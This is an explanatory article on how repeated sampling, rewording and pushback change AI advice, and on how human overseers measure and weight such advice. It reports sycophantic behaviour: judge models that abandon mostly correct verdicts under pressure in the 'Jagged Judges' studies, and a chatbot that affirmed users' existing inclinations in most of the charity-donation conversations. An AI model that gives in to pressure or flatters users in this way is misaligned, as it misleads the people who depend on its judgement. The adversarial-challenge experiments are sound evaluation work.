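# How inconsistency in AI advice affects human reliance and oversight

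## How is reliance on advice measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question. People use them for advice on decisions that a person has to sign, such as whether to grant a loan or open an investigation. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments on how people respond to such advice, borrowing many of their methods from older research on advice between humans.

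Suppose a caseworker gives a model an application for housing support, asks for a recommendation and gets "approve", with a paragraph of reasons. A minute later, the caseworker asks again without changing anything and gets "reject", with equally plausible reasons. Each answer is one draw, a single sample from the many answers the model could have produced, and at most one of the two is right. The caseworker is the overseer, the person who must accept, change or reject the AI's output and who answers for the result. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Microsoft researchers Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu list this variability among the features of generative AI that confuse users and make its output harder to verify.

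The overseer might over-rely on the model by following whichever answer is wrong, perhaps because it came last. Or the overseer might under-rely on it by dismissing the model and deciding against the answer that was right. A caseworker who hoped to approve the application could also keep asking, reword the question or try a different model, and stop as soon as the answer is "approve". This answer shopping can end in a correct decision, but the decision is then based on what the overseer wanted, not on the advice.

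### Trust and reliance

Asking the caseworker about trust in the model would not reveal which of these happened, because reliance means acting on the advice, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work on automation in defining trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. It gives the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and turn down one particular recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

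People's questionnaire answers about trust and reliance match their behavior to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores for trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, a moderate link that accounts for about 18% of the variation in following. Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people can report high trust in a system because it agrees with them. If an AI's advice is inconsistent, a trust score may therefore partly reflect whether the AI was agreeing with the person around the time the researcher asked.

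### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers who want to observe reliance directly mostly use one design, the judge-advisor system, which Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, credit to Sniezek and Buckley's work of 1995. The participant plays the judge. The judge first makes an estimate without help, say of the distance between two capital cities. The experimenter then shows the judge an advisor's estimate of the same distance. Last, the judge gives a final estimate, which may or may not repeat the first. With all three numbers on record, the experimenter can calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge travelled:

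weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who first estimates 100 km, reads advice of 200 km and revises the estimate to 130 km has moved 30 km out of a possible 100, a weight of 0.30. Ignoring the advice scores 0, moving halfway to it scores 0.5, and adopting it fully scores 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

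The formula does not include the true answer, so it does not measure whether the judge gave the advice the right weight. If the real distance is 110 km, the judge in the example has doubled the error from 10 km to 20 km. If it is 180 km, the same weight of 0.30 was far too low. How much weight advice deserves depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor each are.

The weight a judge gives to advice also depends on how far the advice is from the judge's first estimate. In six experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that judges gave the most weight to advice at intermediate distances and less to advice that was very close or very far. Close advice often left the estimate unchanged but made the judge more confident in it, so a weight of 0 does not always mean that the advice had no effect. The effect of distance complicates any study of an inconsistent adviser. If the adviser answers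 105 one time and 160 the next, a judge who started at 100 may weight the two answers differently because of distance alone, whatever the judge thinks of the inconsistency.

### What an average weight conceals

If ten judges each move 30% of the way to the advice, their mean weight is 0.30. The mean is also 0.30 if seven judges ignore the advice and three adopt it fully, although none of them moved 30% of the way.

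Real data look somewhat like the second group, though less extreme. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed three sets of experiments and found that the weights in each clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. They model advice-taking in two stages. The judge first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. A judge who compromises then decides how far to move. On this model, the mean weight equals the probability of adopting, plus the probability of compromising times the average weight among those who compromise. If 10% adopt, 50% compromise with an average weight of 0.40 and 40% decline, the mean is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.40, which is again 0.30.

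In a 2026 meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common strategy overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But studies and individuals differed widely, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised with it. The distinction between strategies matters in practice when an AI changes its answers. A reversal might lead a fifth of overseers to stop using the model while the rest carry on exactly as before, but a researcher who looked only at the mean would conclude that everyone had become slightly more cautious.

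Egocentric discounting is people's tendency to weight their own first estimate more heavily than the advice. In the older studies that Himmelstein and Budescu cite, the mean weight on advice was commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, and judges who did not change their estimates at all lowered those means considerably. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) compared 89 people's use of advice with a calculated optimum in a perceptual task with seven artificial advisers of differing skill and self-knowledge. Participants adjusted to the adviser, but not enough. The University of Milano-Bicocca's account of the study, *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), reports that the bias persisted even when participants had explicit information about their own ability and the adviser's, and that the shortfall was particularly large with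 the best advisers.

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use advice because it comes from an algorithm. The 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that made the term familiar used it to mean avoiding algorithms after seeing them err. Later authors often use it more loosely. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), for example, applies it to a general tendency to underweight or ignore algorithmic advice on subjective matters, such as whether someone will want to see a speed-dating partner again.

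In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed that work and traced the effect to people's initial choice of how to use the advice. People were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm, but those who compromised between the advice and their own judgement did not give an algorithm's advice more weight.

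Appreciation and egocentric discounting can coexist because they involve different comparisons. A judge who gives a human adviser a weight of 0.25 and an algorithm 0.35 gives more weight to the algorithm than to the human, but the most weight to their own opinion.

### Approve or reject

The caseworker's decision can't move partway toward the AI's advice, so researchers count cases. The crudest count is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It can be badly misleading, because an overseer who would have reached the AI's answer on 80 out of 100 files without help has an 80% agreement rate even if they ignore the AI.

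Schemmer and colleagues therefore keep the judge-advisor sequence, with a first answer before the advice, and set aside the cases in which person and AI agreed from the start. They also see an ethical reason to record the first answer: an AI that talks a competent person into an error has done something different from one that merely failed to rescue a person who was already wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, a disagreement means that exactly one side is right, and three measures follow. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, set them out as fractions:

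- The switch rate is the number of cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer, divided by all cases of initial disagreement.
- The share of right advice adopted takes only the cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right, and counts how often the person switched. Papers call this relative positive AI reliance, or RAIR.
- The share of right first answers kept takes the cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong, and counts how often the person held on. Its name in the literature is relative positive self-reliance, or RSR.

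A shortfall on the middle measure is under-reliance, and a shortfall on the last is over-reliance.

Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many real decisions, people see the AI's recommendation before they have formed their own answer. Writing down a first answer may also anchor people to it. The researchers therefore study a simultaneous set-up, in which people see the case and the recommendation together, and count how often they follow right advice and override wrong advice. This is closer to much office practice, but it doesn't show what the overseer would have decided alone. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used the two-step sequence and four used the simultaneous set-up; some used both.

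### Less reliance or better discrimination

People who follow an AI less after seeing it contradict itself may have become more reluctant to take its advice without becoming more careful. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose an overseer and an AI initially disagree on 100 files, with the AI right on 60 and the overseer right on 40.

| | Switch rate | Right advice adopted | Right first answers kept | Correct final decisions |
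|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 36 of 60 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 52 |
| General drop in reliance | 40% | 24 of 60 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 48 |
| Better discrimination | 40% | 36 of 60 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 72 |

The overseer switches on 60% of files at the starting point and 40% in the general drop, in both cases regardless of who is right. Over-reliance falls and under-reliance rises by the same number of percentage points, and accuracy drops slightly because the AI was right more often than the overseer. Better discrimination also gives a switch rate of 40%, but the overseer gives up far fewer right answers than at the starting point and follows just as much good advice. A study that reported only the switch rate could not distinguish the general drop from better discrimination.

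Schoeffer and colleagues separate the amount of reliance from its quality. For example, an AI might be right on seven decisions out of ten, and a person might follow it on seven. All ten decisions come out correct if the person follows the seven right recommendations, but only four do if the person follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the right ones.

Tsuchiya and Baba found something close to the general drop in reliance when people predicted strangers' incomes with advice from three AIs. The average switch rate fell from 0.84 when the AIs agreed to 0.44 when they were split. With split advice, people kept more of their right first answers (0.60, up from 0.21) but adopted much less of the right advice (0.46, down from 0.90). Accuracy after an initial disagreement fell from 0.57 to 0.51.

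A general rise in reliance, on right and wrong advice alike, can look like an improvement. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right on 75% of listings. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, along with written explanations. Participants given the fullest display followed right advice more often than those given the plainest (77.4% against 67.8%) and were more accurate overall (66.9% against 61.8%). They also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), though the differences on wrong advice across the four displays tested could have been due to chance.

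Nearly all of that gain came from participants following a mostly correct adviser more often. At the same rates, with an AI that is right half the time, accuracy would rise only from 55.8% to 56.4%. Even with the fullest display, participants did worse than the AI alone would have.

### One answer at a time

These measures are based on outcomes, so they can count a sensible choice as an error. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is historically right 60% of the time defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but the AI is wrong on this occasion. An outcome-based measure counts this as over-reliance, though few would call the decision unreasonable. The alternative is to assess whether the person followed the AI where it could be expected to do better. Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between systematic errors, which a person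 can learn to spot, and random errors, which show no pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random and undetectable, a person could not tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and the best policy would be to follow the AI always or never, depending on who is more accurate on average.

Outcome-based scores also require a known right answer. Passi and colleagues note that generative AI often produces output that is partly right or has no ready answer key. A housing application may well be such a case.

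The largest gap in measuring reliance on inconsistent advice is in the experimental design. The basic judge-advisor experiment shows each participant one piece of advice per question and allows one revision, so participants cannot shop for answers. Raees and Papangelis find that the field has mostly studied one-off interactions of this sort. Outside the laboratory, the standard measures could misclassify answer shopping. Suppose the caseworker leans towards "approve", gets "reject" twice, gets "approve" on the third try and stops. The caseworker would appear to have simply followed the AI's advice if the log kept only the last answer, and to have overridden it if the log kept only the first. To detect answer shopping, researchers have to let people ask again and record every answer they saw and when they stopped.

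## How much does an AI's advice change when it is asked again?

A complete log of the caseworker's tries might contain five approvals, or three approvals and two rejections. The mix depends on the model, how borderline the case is, and what changed between tries. Repeating the identical question is a different test from rewording it, adding "are you sure?" or putting it to a newer model.

### Sampling and temperature

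A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The standard conversion is

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

where T is the temperature, a setting that some services let users adjust. Suppose only two tokens are in play, "approve" with a score of 2 and "reject" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "approve" has a probability of 73%. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that to 62%, and lowering it to 0.5 raises it to 88%. As the temperature approaches 0 the probability approaches 100%, so "temperature 0" in practice means taking the highest-scoring token every time.

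A chance choice early in an answer can determine its conclusion, because the model computes each new token from all the text before it. For example, the same model may recommend rejecting the applicant if its reasons happen to start with their rent arrears, but recommend approval if they start with the applicant's illness.

### Variation at temperature zero

Most AI services can give different answers to identical questions even with the randomness switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces this variation to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

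Other users' requests change the order. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up the sums for each request, so the caseworker's answer can depend on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the explanation engineers often give, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

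Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the output only where two tokens have nearly equal scores. The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

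When the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The fix slowed processing, and a test batch on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. This version also lets users fix the random seed, so that even an answer sampled at a higher temperature can be reproduced.

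An organisation that runs its own model can make an answer repeatable. This helps with audits, but it doesn't show what other answers the model could have given to the same question. A trivial edit to the question could still produce a different answer.

### From different words to different verdicts

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so counting distinct texts overstates how much the advice changed. Overseers need to know how often the recommendation itself changes.

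In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models give the same answer when asked again, using 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They used a model to condense each case into its facts and the best arguments for each side, then asked three other models, 20 times each at temperature 0, which party should win. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which runs only at temperature 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions the researchers could afford to test. It was probably steadier than GPT-4o despite its higher temperature, so a low temperature setting does not guarantee stable advice.

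Those models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages don't describe current models. They also make reversals look far more common than they would have been for a lawyer who asked twice, because a question counted as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed. If 95% of a model's answers to a question favor the same party, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 answers will differ, but only a 9.5% chance that any two answers will conflict.

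The finding about how the answers differed is less dated. A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument, so an overseer who read just one answer from a pair would have found no flaw in its analysis.

More recent models give more consistent answers when a question is repeated. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tests nine models as judges that grade or classify text, for instance as safe or unsafe. The models are GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Opus, two versions of Grok-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers repeated each question ten times, added a string of random characters to the instructions, and swapped the order of two arguments. Averaged across these three tests, the share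 of verdicts that changed ranged from 2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 9% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. The researchers chose borderline items on purpose, so rates on routine material are probably lower.

AI models can give inconsistent answers even to easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model got every variant right on every repeat. The top score by this measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

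Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right many times in a row. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also widened the gap by keeping only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, so an overseer who uses a model to read scanned forms may see more inconsistency than one who gives it typed text.

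### Financial advice: the model's variation and the client's

A recommendation to put 60% of savings in stocks can drift by a few points without reversing, so studies of financial advice measure how far the recommendation moves. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's own drift from its response to changes in what the client said. The researchers used a US survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, on a four-level scale. They gave seven models 800 real household profiles, each in two versions that kept age, income and wealth at their 2007 values and differed only in the risk answer. For 200 of the households, they also sent every prompt twice, unchanged.

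The table gives the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points. The right-hand column covers only households whose risk answer had changed.

| Model | Same prompt sent twice | Client's risk answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 35.1 |
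| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 34.3 |

Changing the client's answer moved the advice at least eight times as far as resampling did, and more than 50 times as far for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Setting the temperature to 0 did not detectably change this effect. A client who came back after two years and got very different advice would find the adviser erratic, although the model was responding almost mechanically to a different input.

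Some response to a new answer is right, since a client who has become more cautious should hold fewer stocks. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much with a formula from the theory of psychological tests. The 2007 and 2009 answers correlate at 0.47, which they take as the answer's reliability. The other facts in the profile already predict 21% of the variation in answers. The weight that a new answer deserves is then

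(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

so a client who moves one level on the scale has probably changed their underlying attitude by about a third of a level. By this standard the models overreact, and discounting the answer properly would shrink the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. The estimate assumes that a model's response when told that the answer is very reliable shows how it thinks attitude should affect advice. A simpler remedy was to check with the client. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client then corrected the answer, and still let the advice change when the client confirmed it.

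The same-prompt figures in the table may understate how much the models' advice varies, because the profiles were tidy and the models only had to return a number. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used prompts written by members of the public, many of them short and vague. They sent each person's prompt to GPT-5.2 five times and had a second model turn the written advice into numbers. For the median person, the standard deviation across the five answers was 6.5 percentage points for the recommended stock share and $3,220 for recommended yearly spending. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, two answers would differ by about 7 points in stock share on average, more than for any model in the table.

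Translating the advice into numbers accounts for little of this variation. When the researchers translated one fixed piece of advice five times, the median standard deviation was only 1.6 points. The difference between the two studies could come from the model, the vaguer prompts or the free-text format, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Still, Choukhmane and colleagues' conditions are closer to how people ask a chatbot about money.

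### Rewording the question

Rewording a question changes the model's input, so even a fully deterministic system may answer differently. Bakshi and colleagues tried three rewrites on 100 households: an instruction to act in the client's best interest, a version in the client's own voice, and a request for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. The recommendations remained similarly sensitive to the client's answer about risk, whose average effect changed by no more than 2.5 points. The comparison does not measure how far an individual client's recommendation would have moved under another phrasing.

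Sampling noise can also obscure small effects of wording. Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman." The female label lowered the recommended allocation to diversified stock funds by about half a percentage point. No one could detect that by asking twice, because repeated answers to an unchanged prompt vary by several points. Over many clients, though, the noise tends to cancel out, while a shift common to every answer remains.

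### Asking again in the same conversation

When a caseworker asks a question again in the same chat, the model's input includes its earlier answer, so the second answer is not independent of the first. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, isolated the effect of seeing the earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They then invited it to reconsider, with its first answer either visible or masked. Some of these second prompts also quoted advice from another model with a stated accuracy.

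Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and no advice contradicted that answer. Asking again in the same chat can therefore make a model look more consistent than asking in separate chats would.

Gemma gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule warrants, and more than it gave supporting advice. If a model is 75% confident in its answer and a source that is right 70% of the time contradicts it, its confidence should fall to about 56% under Bayes' rule, so it should keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues report the same combination of stubbornness and oversensitivity in GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are also old models by now.

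*Jagged Judges* reports newer results on how models respond to pushback. After each verdict, the researchers challenged the model with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority or an invented claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. On average, a single challenge reversed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 26% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's, but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The claim about reviewers worked best on the first attempt, reversing about 27% of verdicts across all models. When a second AI adapted its arguments over ten turns, only about half of the verdicts still stood after the last turn.

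A model that answers consistently when a question is repeated may still change its answer when challenged. Claude 4.6 Opus was the least inconsistent of the nine models under repetition, at 2%, yet it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained challenge. The effect also depended on the answer format. One expression of mild doubt reversed 14% of two-way verdicts but moved only 0.5% of ratings on a five-point scale by two or more points. Any change to a yes-or-no recommendation is a full reversal, which is a problem for overseers whose decisions take that form.

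These reversals mostly made the verdicts worse. On items with a recorded right answer, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges were from right to wrong, as were 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. Pressure could produce this pattern without singling out correct verdicts. If a judge is right on 60% of two-way items and flips some verdicts at random, about 60% of the flips will be from right to wrong. But accuracy falls either way, and users can easily get the answer they want by challenging the verdict.

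The choice of hard items again inflates the absolute rates. On an unfiltered sample from one of the safety datasets, reversals under scripted challenges were less common by 5 to 13 percentage points. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning in the OpenAI and Claude models, so the ranking may not hold for the settings people use for difficult questions.

### Variation produced by the user

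A user can change an AI's advice without pushing back. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

When the researchers asked the model directly to make the donation decision, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In live conversations it named an amount 64% of the time, and those suggestions averaged £36.7, with a standard deviation of £18.4. Human advisers who named an amount suggested £35.9 on average. A tester who relied on repeated direct queries would have wrongly concluded that the model's advice was perfectly consistent and extremely generous.

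Maier and colleagues attribute the change to the model accommodating the user's point of view. The chat logs support this explanation, since 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. But the experiment did not assign preferences to users at random, so the change could reflect either deference or a reasonable response to people's circumstances. For example, a lower figure may be the right advice for someone who mentions unpaid bills.

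The advice had little effect on how much participants donated. Final donations averaged £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no adviser, and these differences could have been due to chance. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, but they did not clearly rely on it more.

### When the model itself changes

A chatbot's provider can replace the underlying model, so the same question asked months apart may go to two different models. Choukhmane and colleagues reran their GPT-5.2 simulations with a later model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and found much the same overall pattern of saving and investing. The level of risk aversion that best fitted the advice was 5.3 for both models. Advice to many individual clients could still have changed, but the study did not count how often it did.

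In *Jagged Judges*, the share of verdicts a model kept when challenged varied between versions. Averaged across all the challenges, GPT-5 kept 42% of its verdicts, GPT-5.2 kept 70%, and GPT-5.4 kept 59%. An organisation that found one version steady would still have to test the next.

### People asked the same question twice

People also give different answers on different occasions, which psychologists call occasion noise when the case has not changed. In the survey behind the financial audit, 41% of the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times chose a different risk level two years later, though only 7.5% moved by two or more of the four levels. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, and some of those people had surely changed their minds for good reason. In a German retest with no crisis in between, a third of participants still moved by two points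 or more on a 0–10 scale after six months.

These people were describing their own attitudes, which is a different task from an expert judging someone else's case. The AI studies don't directly compare AI with experts. *Jagged Judges* has no human baseline. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used appeals that had divided the judges who heard them, but a split panel shows disagreement between judges, not one judge's inconsistency over time.

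In a fair comparison, a caseworker would review the same file twice, far enough apart to forget it, and the model would get that file in two separate chats. If the model were instead asked "are you sure?" after its first answer, it would seem less consistent for reasons that have little to do with random variation in its answers. Without a fair test on the same files, a housing office can't tell from an AI's 5% reversal rate whether its own staff would do better.

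## How much weight does inconsistent advice deserve?

Even if the housing office learned that its model and its staff reverse themselves equally often, it would not know whose judgement to prefer. How much weight advice deserves depends on how accurate it tends to be, and inconsistency is only one source of error.

### Bias and noise

Suppose the caseworker asks a model to estimate an applicant's weekly living costs. The answer has three parts:

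answer = truth + bias + noise

Bias is error that every draw shares, perhaps because the model relies on out-of-date rents. Noise varies from draw to draw and averages zero. If the bias is b and the noise has a standard deviation of s, the mean of k independent draws has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/k

Averaging reduces the noise, because high and low draws partly cancel, but it does not change the bias. With a bias of b = £6 and a noise standard deviation of s = £10, the expected squared error is 36 + 100 = 136 for one draw and 36 + 20 = 56 for the mean of five, and it cannot fall below 36 however many draws are averaged.

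A second model might have a bias of £12 and a standard deviation of £1. Its answers would vary little, but its expected squared error would be 145 for one draw, slightly worse than the first model's, and still about 144 for the average of five. Repeated asking helps estimate the standard deviation but gives no information about the bias. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a related pattern in a medical case study, where models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores.

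### The best weight

The caseworker also has an estimate of their own. Suppose its error averages zero, has a variance of 100 and is independent of the model's error. If the caseworker gives the advice a weight of w, the final estimate has an expected squared error of

(1 − w)² × 100 + w² × (expected squared error of the advice)

This is smallest when

w = 100 / (100 + expected squared error of the advice)

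| Advice | Its expected squared error | Best weight | Expected squared error of the final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 136 | 0.42 | 58 |
| Mean of five draws | 56 | 0.64 | 36 |
| Mean of very many draws | 36 | 0.74 | 26 |

A single draw is less accurate than the caseworker but still deserves a weight of 0.42, because their independent errors partly cancel. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same rule for two unbiased estimates and concludes that neither should get a weight of zero if both have some finite error.

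In this example, a weight of 0.25, typical of the older studies of human advice, would raise the expected squared error only slightly with one draw, from 58 at the optimal weight to 65. With the mean of five draws, it would raise the error from 36 to 60. Egocentric discounting is therefore a much bigger mistake when the advice is an average.

The calculation treats an error of £20 as four times as bad as one of £10. It also depends on three other assumptions that often fail in practice:

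- **The person's errors are independent of the model's.** If both relied on the same misleading letter, combining their estimates would help less. With a covariance of 30 between the two errors, the best achievable result with one draw is 72, not 58.
- **The person knows how accurate each source is.** Bednarik and Schultze work out the cost of misjudging this. By their formula, a judge who gives an equally accurate adviser a weight of only 0.25 cuts their own error variance by 37.5%, while a simple average would have cut it by 50%. Averaging is the safer choice when it is unclear who is better.
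- **The draws are separate.** Asking for five estimates in one reply doesn't meet this condition. As *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) points out, the five depend on one another because the model generates them in a single pass.

### How much of the error do draws share?

In the example, bias makes up about a quarter of a single draw's expected squared error. In real models, the proportion can be much higher. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. For the median model, error shared by all draws on a question accounted for 91% of the variance in errors. Averaging 30 draws reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. The reduction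 would have been 74% to 79% if the draws had shared no error.

If bias made up 91% of the caseworker's expected squared error of 136, averaging five draws would still leave it at about 126. The best weight would rise only from 0.42 to 0.44, so asking five times would hardly be worth the effort.

These models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and had extended reasoning switched off. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight estimation tasks, with 30 draws each, and found that the benefit of averaging varied widely. Gemini's estimates of how many units of blood people donate each day were off by 17% on average, but their mean was off by only 1%. Claude's estimates of an unnamed retailer's average share price in 2024 clustered tightly around $145, but the true figure was $185. Averaging removed none of the error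 because every estimate was too low. An overseer who saw only the narrow spread of estimates would have had no sign that they were wrong.

### What five identical answers prove

With yes-or-no advice, the caseworker can count answers but not average them. Suppose there are two kinds of questions, and the caseworker can't tell them apart. On 80% of the questions, each answer the model gives is right with probability 0.95. On the other 20%, perhaps because the model misreads a rule, each answer is right with probability 0.2. A single answer is then right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80% of the time.

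Five draws all give the right answer with probability

0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.2⁵ = 0.619

and all give the wrong answer with probability

0.8 × 0.05⁵ + 0.2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.066

When five draws from the model agree, they are therefore right 0.619 / (0.619 + 0.066) = 90% of the time. If five independent advisers were each right 80% of the time on every kind of question, their unanimous answers would be right 0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) = 99.9% of the time. A unanimous answer from the model is thus about 100 times as likely to be wrong as one from the advisers.

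Agreement still carries useful information, as the other possible splits show:

| Split among five draws | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 68% | 90% |
| 4–1 | 25% | 67% |
| 3–2 | 7% | 40% |

When five draws split 3–2, the minority answer is more likely to be correct, because close splits come mostly from questions the model usually gets wrong. This result depends on the invented numbers, but knowing the split is useful more generally. Suppose the caseworker is right on 75% of questions of either kind, independently of the model. Always following a single draw gives 80% accuracy, while following the model only when all five draws agree, and deciding alone otherwise, gives 86%.

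The benefit shrinks if the model is more likely to repeat its errors. If each draw had only a 0.05 probability of being right on the difficult questions, five unanimous draws would be right 80% of the time, and so would 100.

The example assumes that answers to a given question are drawn independently. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* by simulating independent draws from a fixed set of preferences for each question. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement among answers when the majority was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 59% to 93%. The GPT-4.1 answers were responses to prompts written by many different people, which may account for the rest.

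### Voting and semantic entropy

Engineers have used agreement between a model's repeated answers to improve accuracy since at least 2022, when *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, introduced self-consistency voting. The model works through a problem many times, and a program picks the most common final answer. This should help because many valid lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, whereas mistakes tend to scatter. With 40 attempts per question, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

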